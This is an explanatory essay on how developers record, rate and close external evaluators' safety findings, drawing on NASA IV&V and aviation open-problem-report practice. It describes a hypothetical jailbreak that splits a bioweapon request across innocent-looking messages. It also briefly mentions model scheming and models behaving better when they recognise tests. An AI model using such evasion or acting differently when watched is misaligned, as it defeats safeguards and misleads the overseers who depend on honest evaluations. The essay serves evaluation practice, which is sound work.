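# Tracking external evaluators' findings to resolution in frontier AI development

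## What happens to a problem after an outside evaluator reports it

External evaluators are people or organizations outside an AI developer that test its models or review its claims about their safety. The practice is only a few years old. OpenAI, for example, dates its support for independent testing of early model versions to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. Evaluators of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or planning biological experiments, and for misbehavior such as deception. Some also review how the developer manages risk. Their results often appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

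After an outside evaluator reports a problem, someone has to judge how serious it is, the developer has to decide what to do about it, and then someone has to check that the developer did it. In spaceflight, NASA's *SWE-179* requires the manager of a software project to respond to the issues that independent checkers submit and to track them to closure. AI has no common equivalent. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators described a field without standards for how they work with companies or for what their reports include.

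### One finding, from report to closure

In a hypothetical case, a developer adds a filter to its chatbot that is meant to block requests for help with growing dangerous viruses. An evaluator tries to get past the filter 400 times, each time spreading the request over several innocent-looking messages, and succeeds 20 times (5%).

The evaluator writes this up as a *finding*, a specific problem described in enough detail that someone else could reproduce it. The write-up gives the versions of the model and the filter, the wording of the attempts, how many succeeded, and what the chatbot gave away in the 20 successful cases. A write-up that said only "the safeguards seem weak" would be useless, because nobody could use it to tell six months later whether the problem had gone away.

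*Severity* comes next. It is a rating of how much harm the finding could cause, or how far it undermines a conclusion the developer has drawn. Even a 5% failure rate can be serious because users can try again. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at 14 attempts and 90% at 45. Severity also depends on what the model released, since twenty passages from a textbook matter much less than twenty working protocols. The evaluator and the developer can easily disagree about the rating, and it is worth arguing over because a developer will put a severe finding ahead of other work and a minor one behind it.

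The developer then records a *disposition*, its decision on the finding, with reasons. It has five options.

| Disposition | What the developer does in the invented case | What someone should confirm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix | Retrains the filter to read whole conversations instead of single messages | The same attack and close variants of it now fail |
| Mitigate | Leaves the filter alone but suspends accounts after a few blocked attempts | Suspension comes soon enough to stop repeated tries |
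| Accept the risk | Has a named executive sign off on living with the 5%, with reasons | The executive had the authority, and the reasons are true |
| Defer | Puts the repair off until the next model, with a date | The finding stays open until the repair arrives |
| Reject | Replies that the test left out a second filter that real customers face | The second filter exists and stops the attack |

*Risk acceptance* means that a named person with authority agrees to leave the problem unfixed. The chatbot's users face the same 5% as they would if the developer had ignored the evaluator, but there is now a record of the decision and the reason for it. If the executive's reason was that the model knew too little virology to be of real help, anyone can reopen the question when the company trains a model that knows more.

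*Closure* is the formal end of a finding, after someone has confirmed that the developer carried out its disposition. Confirming a fix requires a retest, ideally by the evaluator who raised the problem, with enough attempts to catch a fix that only partly works. A filter that still fails 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting through 20 fresh attempts without a failure. It takes 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%, and even then the evaluator has tested only one method of attack.

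Something like this cycle exists in AI. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described a sequence of testing, fixes and further testing to NPR, all before a company decides on a release. Outsiders can see little of it. "Transparency is quite poor overall right now," said Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum.

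### Who the evaluators are

The US and UK governments each run an evaluation body. Their AI Safety Institutes published their first joint test of a model in November 2024. In 2025 they became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute, respectively. OpenAI listed both bodies among its outside testers, along with the independent groups METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, in survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

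METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests how well models work on their own and reviews developers' *risk reports*, in which companies present their arguments and evidence about how much risk their models pose. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apollo Research specializes in testing models for scheming, which is when a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended it to have. SecureBio, another nonprofit, covers biology. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is a newer evaluator.

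Until 2026 most of these groups worked from outside the developers, often testing a nearly finished model shortly before its release. In autumn 2026 some became embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff. Six METR employees had hardware and office space at Anthropic by mid-October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

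### How independent they are

In critical software, outside checking has long been called *independent verification and validation*, or IV&V. Verification establishes whether the software matches its specification, and validation whether it does the job people need. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) requires independence from the developer in technique, management and budget. It also defines assessing to include tracking corrective actions to closure, so a NASA checker's work continues after the report. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, written in the early 1990s for a study of Space Shuttle software, gives the fullest plain account of the three kinds of independence.

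Technical independence means that the checkers had no part in building the system, form their own understanding of it, and use their own tools where they can. AI evaluators are fairly independent in this sense, since they bring their own people and usually their own tests, but they still depend on the developer for access to the model and sometimes for much of the evidence. When METR reviewed an Anthropic pilot risk report in 2025, it drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees that Anthropic supplied.

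Managerial independence is where AI evaluators are weakest. The committee wanted the checkers to sit in a separate organization and to decide for themselves what to test, how, on what schedule, and which technical issues to act on. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and developers also decide how much time evaluators get. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the model GPT-6 Astra before release, but that it got four and cut the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. An evaluator with only four days to find problems is unlikely to have time to check the fixes too.

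Evaluators are financially independent only if someone outside the development effort controls their budget. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to keep relations "cordial". Accenture's position is more awkward. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted, and a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing this sort of side business.

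Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This test is looser than NASA's *SWE-141*, which rules out even a perceived conflict of interest between developer and checker. A firm of Accenture's size could probably take Anthropic's fees and still pass Anthropic's test, but it would have more trouble passing NASA's.

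The word "embedded" can mislead readers who come to AI from this older literature. The committee used it for a team that is on the developer's payroll and reports to the same level of management as the programmers, and it considered such a team barely independent. METR's staff at Anthropic have a different employer, but some of what the committee learned about the distance between checkers and developers probably applies to them too. The US Air Force told the committee that findings arrive later the farther the checkers are from daily work. The committee itself worried that checkers who sit beside the developers face peer pressure and may approve a faulty group decision without noticing.

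### Three kinds of finding

The 5% failure is a *flaw in a model or safeguard*, as are most published findings about AI. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* covered the joint government test of 2024, in which the institutes used jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions) on Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and obtained "answers that should have been prevented". Anthropic's statement in the article welcomed the testing but did not mention the jailbreaks, so readers could not tell from the article whether anyone had rated the problem, fixed it or accepted it. Flaws can also be in the model's own behavior. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

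Suppose the developer in the invented case had promised to test its filter every week, and the evaluator discovers that the testing stopped in March. This is a *failure in the developer's practice*, even if the filter works perfectly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for examining such practices because many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For instance, a risk can depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Evaluators can hardly see this from outside. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and adds that no standards yet exist for how they should report what they find.

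Finally, suppose the developer had claimed in its risk report that the filter stops nearly all attempts, and had concluded that the chatbot adds little to the danger of a man-made epidemic. The evaluator's 20 successes would then be evidence of a *weakness in the safety argument*. Evaluators also report such weaknesses without testing a model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, judges each of the report's major claims on three dimensions, the first being whether the evidence provided is adequate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organizing the whole evaluation around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims.

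### Why a weak argument is harder to close than a bug

A tester can usually check a fix for a software bug by rerunning the case that exposed it. If the program returned the wrong value before, the tester sees whether it now returns the right one. The 5% failure is less clear-cut because the result is a rate, but the evaluator can still rerun the attack.

When an evaluator objects to an argument, there is no test to rerun. The evaluator might object that "nearly all" rests on attacks that the developer's own staff thought up. The developer then responds with more evidence, and the objection is resolved when the evaluator finds that evidence convincing. Competent evaluators may disagree about whether it is, and they may not be able to examine it properly. For example, the Anthropic report that METR reviewed relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey,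 but only summarized them. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company.

Severity is also hard to judge when the problem is a weakness in an argument. It depends on how far the weakness undermines the conclusion, and a conclusion can still hold if other reasons support it. An evaluator may agree that the risk is low but think the developer has failed to show it. It is unclear whether the developer should then provide a better argument or need do nothing until the risk rises.

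The developer in the invented case could collect better evidence, or improve the filter until "nearly all" is true. It could also just change "nearly all" to "most", which is easier. The rewording answers the objection, but dangerous requests get through as often as before. Someone who closes findings by comparing the old text with the new would miss that the filter hasn't improved.

Even a good response to a finding can become outdated. A bug fix generally holds until somebody changes the software around it, whereas a safety argument can also fail when the company trains a more capable model, even if nobody changes the argument's text. The test results supporting the argument can also be unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings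 of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognize tests and behave better during them.

Such findings are still no less important than bugs, because a developer that relies on its safety argument when it decides to release a model needs to know where the argument is weak. But Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in those decisions, and their weight depends partly on how they are recorded. How do evaluators and developers record and close findings now? What have developers done when they disagreed with an evaluator? Would a formal duty to answer every finding make AI development safer, or mostly produce paperwork?

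## How NASA's independent checkers log, rate and close software issues

Requirement 3.6.5 of NPR 7150.2, NASA's software engineering requirements, requires project managers to respond to independent checkers and track their issues and risks to closure. NASA added it in revision C and kept it unchanged in revision D. It applies only to projects that have independent verification and validation (IV&V). NASA requires IV&V for Category 1 projects, its top tier, for Category 2 projects with a Class A or Class B payload, and for any other project that the head of a mission directorate selects.

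NASA's assurance standard requires the checkers to record and communicate the defects they find, and then to ensure that the project addresses them. Software assurance staff must confirm that the project manager is responding to the checkers and tracking each item.

### What goes into the record

Checkers submit both issues and risks. An issue is an existing defect in something the project has produced, such as a requirement, design, test plan or piece of code. A risk is a problem that might arise later. Checkers manage risks through a separate procedure, and NASA's *S3001* (2017) provides the guidelines for it. They record issues in a Technical Issue Memorandum (TIM). NASA's *8.53*, a page of its software engineering handbook, describes the TIM as the formal way to document one or more instances of a defect and communicate them to the project.

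A hypothetical spacecraft counts time in milliseconds with a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after 2³² milliseconds, or 49.7 days. To avoid executing the same command twice, the software accepts a command only if its time stamp is later than that of the last command it accepted. If the spacecraft accepts a command on day 49, it will reject every command sent after the counter restarts on day 49.7 until the counter passes 49 days again, on day 98.7. The project's engineers have never seen the fault because their longest test lasted ten days.

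A checker who spots this in the code has to record more than "commands may fail". NASA's *7.27*, the handbook's page on defect records, lists the minimum fields for any software defect: the dates it was opened and closed, its severity, the component it affects, its type, its status, and a description with the rationale for the disposition. The handbook's sample log for small projects adds an issue number, an owner, a deadline for the response and the checkers' confirmation of closure. Older NASA guidance on verification results also includes how the test environment differs from the operational one and how that affects the result. The project team may well ask about that difference here, because the checker moved a simulator's clock forward instead of running a flight computer for 50 days.

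NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the technical framework of the agency's IV&V Program, adds an internal peer review of every issue rated Severity 1 or 2 before the project sees it. Under the framework, the checkers also produce anomaly reports and task reports. Reports that support a milestone review must at least identify any high-severity issues, state whether the project's technical documents meet the milestone's criteria, and recommend next steps. The framework draws many of its concepts from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation.

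### Who sets the severity, and on what scale

The first rating has to come from the checkers because the extra peer review depends on it and happens before submission. The project manager then evaluates the issue's validity, scope and potential impact, and may disagree with the checkers.

NASA has several severity scales that are easy to mix up. The IV&V Program numbers its ratings and gives the most serious issues the lowest numbers. Each project's IV&V plan must list and describe the impact and severity ratings, and NASA refers the plan's writers to S3105, the program's guidelines for writing TIMs. *R039*, a NASA handbook page on the danger of neglecting IV&V findings, describes a Severity 1 finding as an immediate threat to mission success, user safety or the system's ability to operate, and a Severity 2 finding as a major risk that needs to be resolved in the near term.

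For software defects in general, whoever finds them, NASA recommends a scale of five levels:

| Level | Some of the criteria | One of NASA's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or injury; loss of a capability essential to the primary mission | The software rejects commands because its clock has rolled over |
| 2. Critical | Degradation of an essential capability; a large cut in design margins | Processor overhead falls from 20% to 5% |
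| 3. Moderate | Loss of a nonessential capability; degradation of an essential one that has a workaround | Automated commanding fails and operators send commands by hand |
| 4. Minor | Inconvenience to operators; code that is harder to maintain | Unused code |
| 5. Communications or editorial | Unclear documents or messages | A display shows the wrong time zone |

The handbook's advice to small projects includes another scale (critical, high, medium, low), but only as an example. Project managers must also define severity levels for software defects under a separate requirement, listed in NASA's *12.00 Software Non-conformance or Defect Management Activity Overview*. NASA has advised them to use few levels, with major and minor as the minimum.

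The clock fault matches NASA's example of a catastrophic defect, but the project could argue for "moderate" because operators could restart the computer every 40 days and clear the stored time stamp. A defect qualifies for a level by meeting any one of its criteria, and this one arguably meets criteria at two levels. The scale has no rule for choosing between them. The two sides would then be arguing about how far to trust operators to remember the restart, and a more precise definition of "catastrophic" wouldn't settle that.

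NASA's checkers can log a gap in the evidence in the same system as a bug and give it the same top rating. One example in *R039* is a Severity 1 defect in traceability, the links from each requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it. If those links are missing, a function that the spacecraft needs in an emergency may have gone unchecked, and the safety evaluation is incomplete even if the function works perfectly. Such a gap is the closest thing in the NASA process to a finding against an AI developer's safety argument.

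### How the project answers

The manager's response has to address the issue, mitigate it or justify accepting it, and include a realistic timeline and a person responsible for the work. NASA advises the project, before choosing, to consider how a change would affect cost, schedule, performance, safety and the rest of the software, and to compare the risk of making the change with the risk of leaving the issue alone. Leaving a known defect in place is sometimes safer, because late changes to flight software can introduce new faults.

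The handbook gives small projects more specific advice. They should acknowledge an issue within one to three business days and give it an initial disposition of accepted, deferred or rejected. A fuller reply should follow, with the root cause, a plan for resolving the issue, any effect on the schedule, and agreement on what will count as closure. Deferrals and rejections need a justification.

"Accepted" seems to have two meanings in these records. In the small-project advice, it appears to mean that the project agrees the issue is real and will work on it. In the statistics that NASA recommends for IV&V issues, "accepted by project" is an alternative to "open" and "closed", and seems to mean that the project will live with the problem. Someone who combined two projects' logs could easily count promised repairs as accepted risks.

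In the invented case, the project agrees that the fault is real and changes how the software compares time stamps. The new code subtracts the last accepted stamp from the new one, modulo 2³², and accepts the command if the result is more than zero and less than 2³¹. For example, if the last accepted stamp was 2³² − 1,000 and the new one, just after the restart, is 1,000, the result is 2,000 and the spacecraft accepts the command. As the closure criterion, the two sides agree that the spacecraft must accept valid commands both before and after the counter restarts.

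### Confirming the fix

NASA advises closing a record only after someone has verified that the corrective action is complete and that test reports and other documents reflect it. For Severity 1 and 2 findings, NASA recommends requiring objective evidence, such as new test results, revalidation of the software or an independent audit, and keeping that evidence for later audits. Under NASA's older guidance on verification results, the project should also obtain and record approval for closing the issue.

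The checker sets the simulator's clock to just before the restart and sends commands before and after it, all of which the spacecraft accepts. The checker then runs a test the criterion didn't mention, leaving the spacecraft without commands for 30 days. Thirty days is 2,592,000,000 milliseconds, which is more than 2³¹ (2,147,483,648), so the new code treats the next command as an old one and rejects it. The repair works only if the gap between commands stays below 24.9 days. After a longer gap, the spacecraft rejects every command until 49.7 days have passed since the last one it accepted.

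*IVV 09-1* also requires the checkers to evaluate how corrections affect work they have already finished. They look for new hazards or security weaknesses, check whether the correction undoes the project's earlier resolution of a hazard, and plan to repeat the tasks that the change affects. For example, a repair to the clock comparison could send them back to an analysis of how the spacecraft wakes from a long hibernation, even if they had signed it off months before.

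The manager must also assess the process that produced any high-severity software defect. The obvious lesson here is that a ten-day test is too short to reach a 49.7-day restart. Similarly, whenever IV&V finds something that NASA's software assurance staff missed, NASA asks them to work out why and improve their own methods.

### Leaving a problem unfixed

With launch close, the project decides against a second change to the code. It can accept the remaining problem, but the record should then show that a risk remains. Under NASA's guidance, every defect left unfixed at launch should have an operations note (Ops Note) that documents the mitigation and the effect on operations. In this case, the mitigation is for operators to send at least one command every 20 days.

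NASA also recommends tracking the number and severity of Ops Notes as a measure of operational complexity. One such instruction is easy to follow, but forty could overload control room staff, even if each is harmless by itself. If the project defers a repair, it should document the defect and track it for later missions. Aviation regulators have their own classes for problems that remain open at approval.

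The completed log entry might look like this. It combines NASA's minimum fields for defects with the fields from the small-project log. It is not the IV&V Program's own form.

| Field | Entry in the invented case |
| --- | --- |
| Issue number | TIM-014 |
| Date opened | The day the checkers submitted it, after peer review |
| Component | Command-handling software |
| Type | Code defect, with a gap in the test plan |
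| Description | After the counter restarts at 49.7 days, the spacecraft can reject valid commands for up to seven weeks |
| Severity | 1 when opened; 3 for the problem that remains |
| Owner | Lead flight software engineer |
| Response deadline | Three business days to acknowledge, three weeks for a plan |
| Closure criterion | The spacecraft accepts valid commands before and after the restart |
| Disposition | Fix the comparison; accept the new limit of 24.9 days between commands |
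| Rationale | Another change would mean retesting all command handling before launch, and regular commands avoid the problem |
| Closure evidence | Passed restart test, failed 30-day test, Ops Note |
| Checkers' confirmation | The original fault is gone, and the record describes the remaining risk correctly |
| Status | Closed for this flight; new record opened for the next one |
| Date closed | The day both sides signed |

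If the log had only a status field, it would show only "closed", and readers could not tell that the spacecraft still has a limit. The failed test is also worth keeping, because an engineer who reuses the code on a mission with a three-month silence would need to see it.

### When the project and the checkers disagree

The project could have pointed out that its repair met the agreed criterion and asked the checkers to close the issue. The checkers could have replied that the criterion was too narrow. In its guidance on requirement 3.6.5, NASA urges the two teams to reach consensus as they resolve or accept each issue, but the requirement itself does not mention consensus. A manager who has responded to the issue, tracked it and documented a reason for accepting it has apparently complied, even if the checkers still object.

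In practice, then, consensus may mean agreement about what is in the record. The checkers can think the project should repair the code again and still agree that the log describes the defect and the decision accurately. Engineers on the next mission will at least find an accurate record.

The checkers must ensure that the project addresses defects, but what this requires is unclear because the project manager decides how to respond. The two duties are compatible if a documented acceptance counts as "addressing" a defect, and NASA's guidance generally treats it that way. *IVV 09-1* is also vague about who closes an issue, describing closure "by the Mission Project and/or IV&V". The advice for small projects is stricter and has the checkers formally approve each closure, for instance by email. They could then keep an issue open against the manager's wishes, although the advice does not make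 their approval a condition of launch.

Checkers who can't persuade the manager can escalate the issue through the process described in the IV&V plan. At milestone reviews, where managers decide whether the project is ready for its next stage, checkers present their findings and recommend whether to proceed. If the project is slow to act, software assurance staff should raise the delay through their own chain of command and tell decision-makers about the resulting risk. NASA's *8.06*, a handbook page on overseeing IV&V, quotes an earlier edition of the assurance standard under which checkers send findings to program management without needing the developer's approval, even if the developer disputes a finding.

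These routes work because NASA is usually the customer as well as the checkers' employer. When a contractor hires checkers for its own software, NASA finds it harder to learn what they have found. It therefore uses a surveillance team, which attends meetings between the contractor and the checkers, reads the IV&V plan, asks for the checkers' reports and makes sure that findings reach the right people. An AI developer that hires its own evaluator resembles the contractor, but it usually has no customer like NASA to send a surveillance team.

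Escalation can also delay a project. In one of the handbook's short case descriptions, a software team and its checkers had not agreed on closure criteria. The checkers kept flagging risks as unresolved, and progress stalled while the two sides argued over whether the corrections were good enough. NASA's remedy is to agree on the criteria early. Early agreement would have helped with the clock fault only if someone had anticipated a long silence at that stage.

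### What the counts can show

The handbook documents this procedure much better than its results. Its case descriptions support responding promptly to issues. One team put off fixing critical defects that IV&V had found early and paid for expensive repairs during integration testing. Another misunderstood or ignored its checkers' issues and discovered performance gaps late. But the descriptions name no projects and give no costs, so they are weak evidence that tracking issues to closure prevents failures. NASA also reports that its IV&V Program has experience of issues found well into the operation of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, despite the work of the agency's best engineers. This is a good argument for having independent checkers, but it doesn't show how much the formal duty to answer them adds.

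NASA recommends counting IV&V issues by severity, development phase and status, and tracking the ratio of open to closed issues over time. A growing number of old, open Severity 1 issues would be a clear warning. A good closure rate is harder to interpret. A project that fixed 60 of 100 issues, accepted 30 without fixing them and left 10 open could report a 90% closure rate if it counted acceptance as closure.

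Time to closure can mislead even more. NASA says its internal programs typically close defects for a given flight or build and open new records for future builds. A defect that survives three six-month builds could therefore appear as three records, each closed after six months. The average time to closure would be six months even though the defect had not been fixed.

Issue counts are also hard to compare between projects. A TIM can cover several instances of a defect, so two teams that find the same faults can submit different numbers of TIMs. Developers outnumber checkers by orders of magnitude, and the checkers concentrate on the software they consider riskiest, so a component with no recorded issues may be one the checkers never examined. Inconsistent severity definitions and tracking practices have hampered comparison across NASA's programs, and the agency now recommends standard severity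 levels, a minimum set of data fields and a central database of defects.

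## How aircraft software is approved with known problems still open

An airliner can carry passengers while its manufacturer and the regulator both know of faults in its software. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, allows this if the developer discloses every problem that remains when the product comes up for approval and justifies leaving it unfixed. RTCA, a US standards organization, published the standard in 2011, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to show that software meets their rules.

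The developer discloses open problems in the software accomplishment summary, its final account of the project for the authority. The summary identifies the exact version of the software, describes how the team built and checked it, explains any departures from the agreed plans, and states that the software complies with the standard. Under DO-178C, the entry for each open problem should include a description, any limits on how the aircraft or its equipment can be used, any potential effect on safety, the reason for leaving it open, and any measures that reduce its effect.

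A companion document, DO-248C, offered a way to sort these problems into numbered types, but companies interpreted the types differently, so the two regulators wrote joint guidance. EASA published *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) first, and the FAA followed with the nearly identical *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), also known as AC 20-189. The FAA issued a companion, *Best Practices for Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), the same day. The guidance is voluntary, but a company that prefers another method has to convince the regulator that it works.

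### When a problem counts as closed

A problem report can describe faulty behavior, a failure to follow the development process, or an error in the project's documents. It is *recorded* once someone has written it up and *classified* once someone has put it in a category. It is *resolved* when the developer has corrected or fully mitigated the problem and verified the result. It is *closed* only after a formal review has confirmed that the resolution is effective. EASA's example of such a review is sign-off by a change control board, the group in a company that authorizes design changes.

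An open problem report is one that has not been closed at the time of approval, so the list includes problems whose repair works but lacks its final review, and problems the company has decided to accept. Under this definition, the hypothetical NASA project with a 90% closure rate would have 40 open reports out of 100, or fewer if it had fully mitigated some of the problems it accepted.

However, the formal review can be entirely internal. The guidance does not call for the person who found the problem to confirm the repair, while NASA advises small projects to get their independent checkers' approval.

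### Four classes of open problem

Aviation regulators grade failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. A catastrophic failure would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of those on board. A hazardous one would greatly reduce safety margins, or kill or seriously injure a few people. A major one would significantly reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload, and a minor one would do so only slightly. The classes for open problem reports build on these grades.

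| Class | What belongs in it | What the developer must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant | Problems that may lead to a major failure or worse, or affect compliance with operating rules | Why the safety effect is acceptable, and any limits on use |
| Functional | Other problems that affect, or could affect, how something works | Why the safety effect is minor or absent, and any limits on use |
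| Process | Lapses in the development process that cannot affect safety or function | How far the lapse weakens assurance in the product, and why it is harmless |
| Life-cycle data | Errors in requirements, designs, test records and similar material, with no process lapse behind them | Why the error cannot affect safety or function |

Each report gets only one class, the highest that applies. This rule matters most when evidence is missing. If a lapse in the process left a requirement only partly tested, EASA requires the developer to treat the report as significant or functional, rather than "process", until it knows whether the untested function is safe.

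The equipment maker, the developer of each system and the aircraft manufacturer each classify the open problem reports at their own level, and the aircraft manufacturer is responsible for the process as a whole. A supplier often can't tell how its product's faults would affect a particular aircraft, so if a report could be "functional" in one aircraft and "significant" in another, the supplier should classify it as significant. The supplier can take its own mitigations into account, but it can include another company's only after validating them with that company.

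Under the FAA guidance, a significant problem can stay open at approval if there is enough mitigation or justification to show that its effect on safety is acceptable. Otherwise, the company should resolve it before approval. The guidance uses the word "resolved", so the formal review can apparently wait until after approval. The company also has to determine the technical cause of every significant or functional problem, any resulting restrictions, and how the problem relates to other open reports. The authority receives the summary of open reports on request and may help decide what to do about them.

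### One report through classification

Engine makers face the supplier's difficulty. When a regulator certifies an engine separately from the aircraft, it classes even a complete loss of thrust as a minor effect, though the effect on an aircraft in flight may be much worse.

In an invented case, a new engine's control software reads the outside air temperature from the aircraft's data network. If the reading disappears for 0.2 to 1 second, the software substitutes a default value and cuts thrust by 10% for 12 seconds. The engine maker traces the cause to a timer that starts too early. Correcting the timer would require repeating weeks of thrust tests, and approval is close. The maker records the problem as PR-212. Since it cannot confirm that the effect would be minor on every aircraft that might use the engine, it classifies the report as significant.

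The aircraft manufacturer also knows that its aircraft has two engines and can climb safely after losing one entirely. A 10% thrust cut in one engine reduces total thrust by 5%, so PR-212 by itself looks functional.

But the manufacturer must also check for related reports, and it finds PR-388, which concerns the electrical system. When the crew switches between generators, the data network restarts and every reading disappears for half a second. The manufacturer's engineers had considered this harmless. Together, the two faults cut the thrust of both engines by 10% at once, perhaps just after takeoff on a hot day. The manufacturer can't show that this would be minor, so it classifies PR-212 as significant again, along with PR-388.

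The manufacturer could forbid crews to switch generators at low altitude, which would be an operational restriction. It decides to repair the electrical system instead, and tests confirm that the readings now continue through a switch. PR-212 drops back to functional. On the day of approval the change control board has not yet reviewed the electrical repair, so PR-388 is resolved but still counts as open. The entry for PR-212 would look something like this:

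| Required information | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Identification | PR-212 |
| Affected item | Engine control software |
| Summary | Brief loss of thrust when temperature data drops out |
| Description | The software uses a default temperature and cuts thrust by 10% for 12 seconds |
| Conditions | A gap of 0.2 to 1 second in the temperature data |
| Class | Functional |
| Related reports | PR-388, resolved |
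| Mitigation | The repaired electrical system keeps the data flowing when generators switch, so one switch no longer affects both engines |
| Limits on use | None |

The engine software is the same as it was when the report was classed as significant. During the consultation on the guidance, Rolls-Royce argued that a mitigation should help justify leaving a problem open but should not lower its class, because somebody might later change the hardware the mitigation depends on without reassessing the report. The regulators replied that most reports would then be significant and the essential ones would be harder to see. They have a point about crowded lists, but someone redesigning the electrical system five years later would see no warning in the label "functional" and would need to read the mitigation entry.

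### What the industry disputed

EASA's *Regular update of AMC-20* (2018), the draft of the new guidance, gives the regulators' reasons for it. US and European guidance differed, guidance for software, hardware and whole systems was inconsistent, and years of use had exposed several problems in EASA's existing text. EASA had been giving guidance on problem reports in memoranda. Its *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), the proposal for one of these memoranda, has a chapter on problem reports.

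The regulators clearly had long lists of open problems in mind, though these were not among the stated reasons. One aim of the draft was to avoid discussing with applicants how they would reduce their backlogs or how many open reports were acceptable. Brazil's regulator, ANAC, wanted a provision on large numbers of open reports, which are hard to analyze together and may indicate an immature product. Its comment appears in EASA's *Regular update of AMC-20* (2020), which contains 420 comments on the draft and a related hardware document, with the regulators' replies. The regulators fully agreed with ANAC's concern but set no limit. They preferred that companies deal with problems early in development, and kept the option of asking for a plan to reduce the backlog.

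In *Regular update of AMC-20* (2018), the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) submitted 48 comments consolidated from members of three trade associations. In three of the comments, manufacturers called a proposal a burden. EASA understated these objections when it concluded that none of the comments had raised any controversy.

The first concerned suppliers. The draft required them to assume the worst effect they could anticipate and to ignore any mitigation controlled by a company higher in the supply chain. GAMA wanted both provisions removed. The regulators compromised by allowing suppliers to take credit for another company's mitigation if the suppliers validated it first.

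GAMA also objected to compiling every report from every level for the whole aircraft. Another commenter, writing for the avionics company Astronautics, warned that summaries could contain hundreds of minor reports, some too technical for their recipients to understand. The regulators agreed that a summary could consist of the suppliers' own summaries, but they insisted on full access to the detail and would not accept the number of reports as a reason to leave any out.

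The regulators kept the requirement to assess the combined effects of open problems. GAMA had pointed out that two problems that are minor separately can be major together, and that assessing combinations could also be a burden. The regulators also kept the requirement to find the technical cause. Industry had argued, correctly, that finding the cause can take much longer than the repair, and that a company can sometimes design a sound mitigation without knowing the cause. But a mitigation for a fault that nobody understands may cover only the circumstances in which testers happened to see it.

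The most worrying comments were about problems that never reached the list. A commenter identified as T. Reeve had seen many clients keep unresolved faults in categories such as "deferred" or "product improvement". A regulator would discover these only by watching someone search the database for everything not closed. GAMA reported that some organizations classified code problems as the most trivial of the old types and used this to justify skipping a review. In response to these and other complaints, the regulators deleted a catch-all class called "other". They also told Reeve that no class should be hidden, but that genuine improvements are not problem reports, so a company still decides, at least at first, whether something is a problem or an improvement. Both accounts are anecdotal, and neither commenter said how common the practice was.

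The consultation contains no evidence that sorting open problems makes flying safer. The regulators expected the new guidance to save money and have no effect on safety.

### The missing alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. In every MAX, an "AOA Disagree" alert was supposed to appear on the pilots' displays if the two readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. On May 5, 2019, Boeing said its engineers had discovered in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. The display software delivered to Boeing had linked the alert to the indicator. A company review concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, and Boeing left the fix for the next planned display software update.

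The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that Boeing had postponed the correction until 2020 and had not told the FAA or its customers about the fault until after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. A second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killed 157 people the following March.

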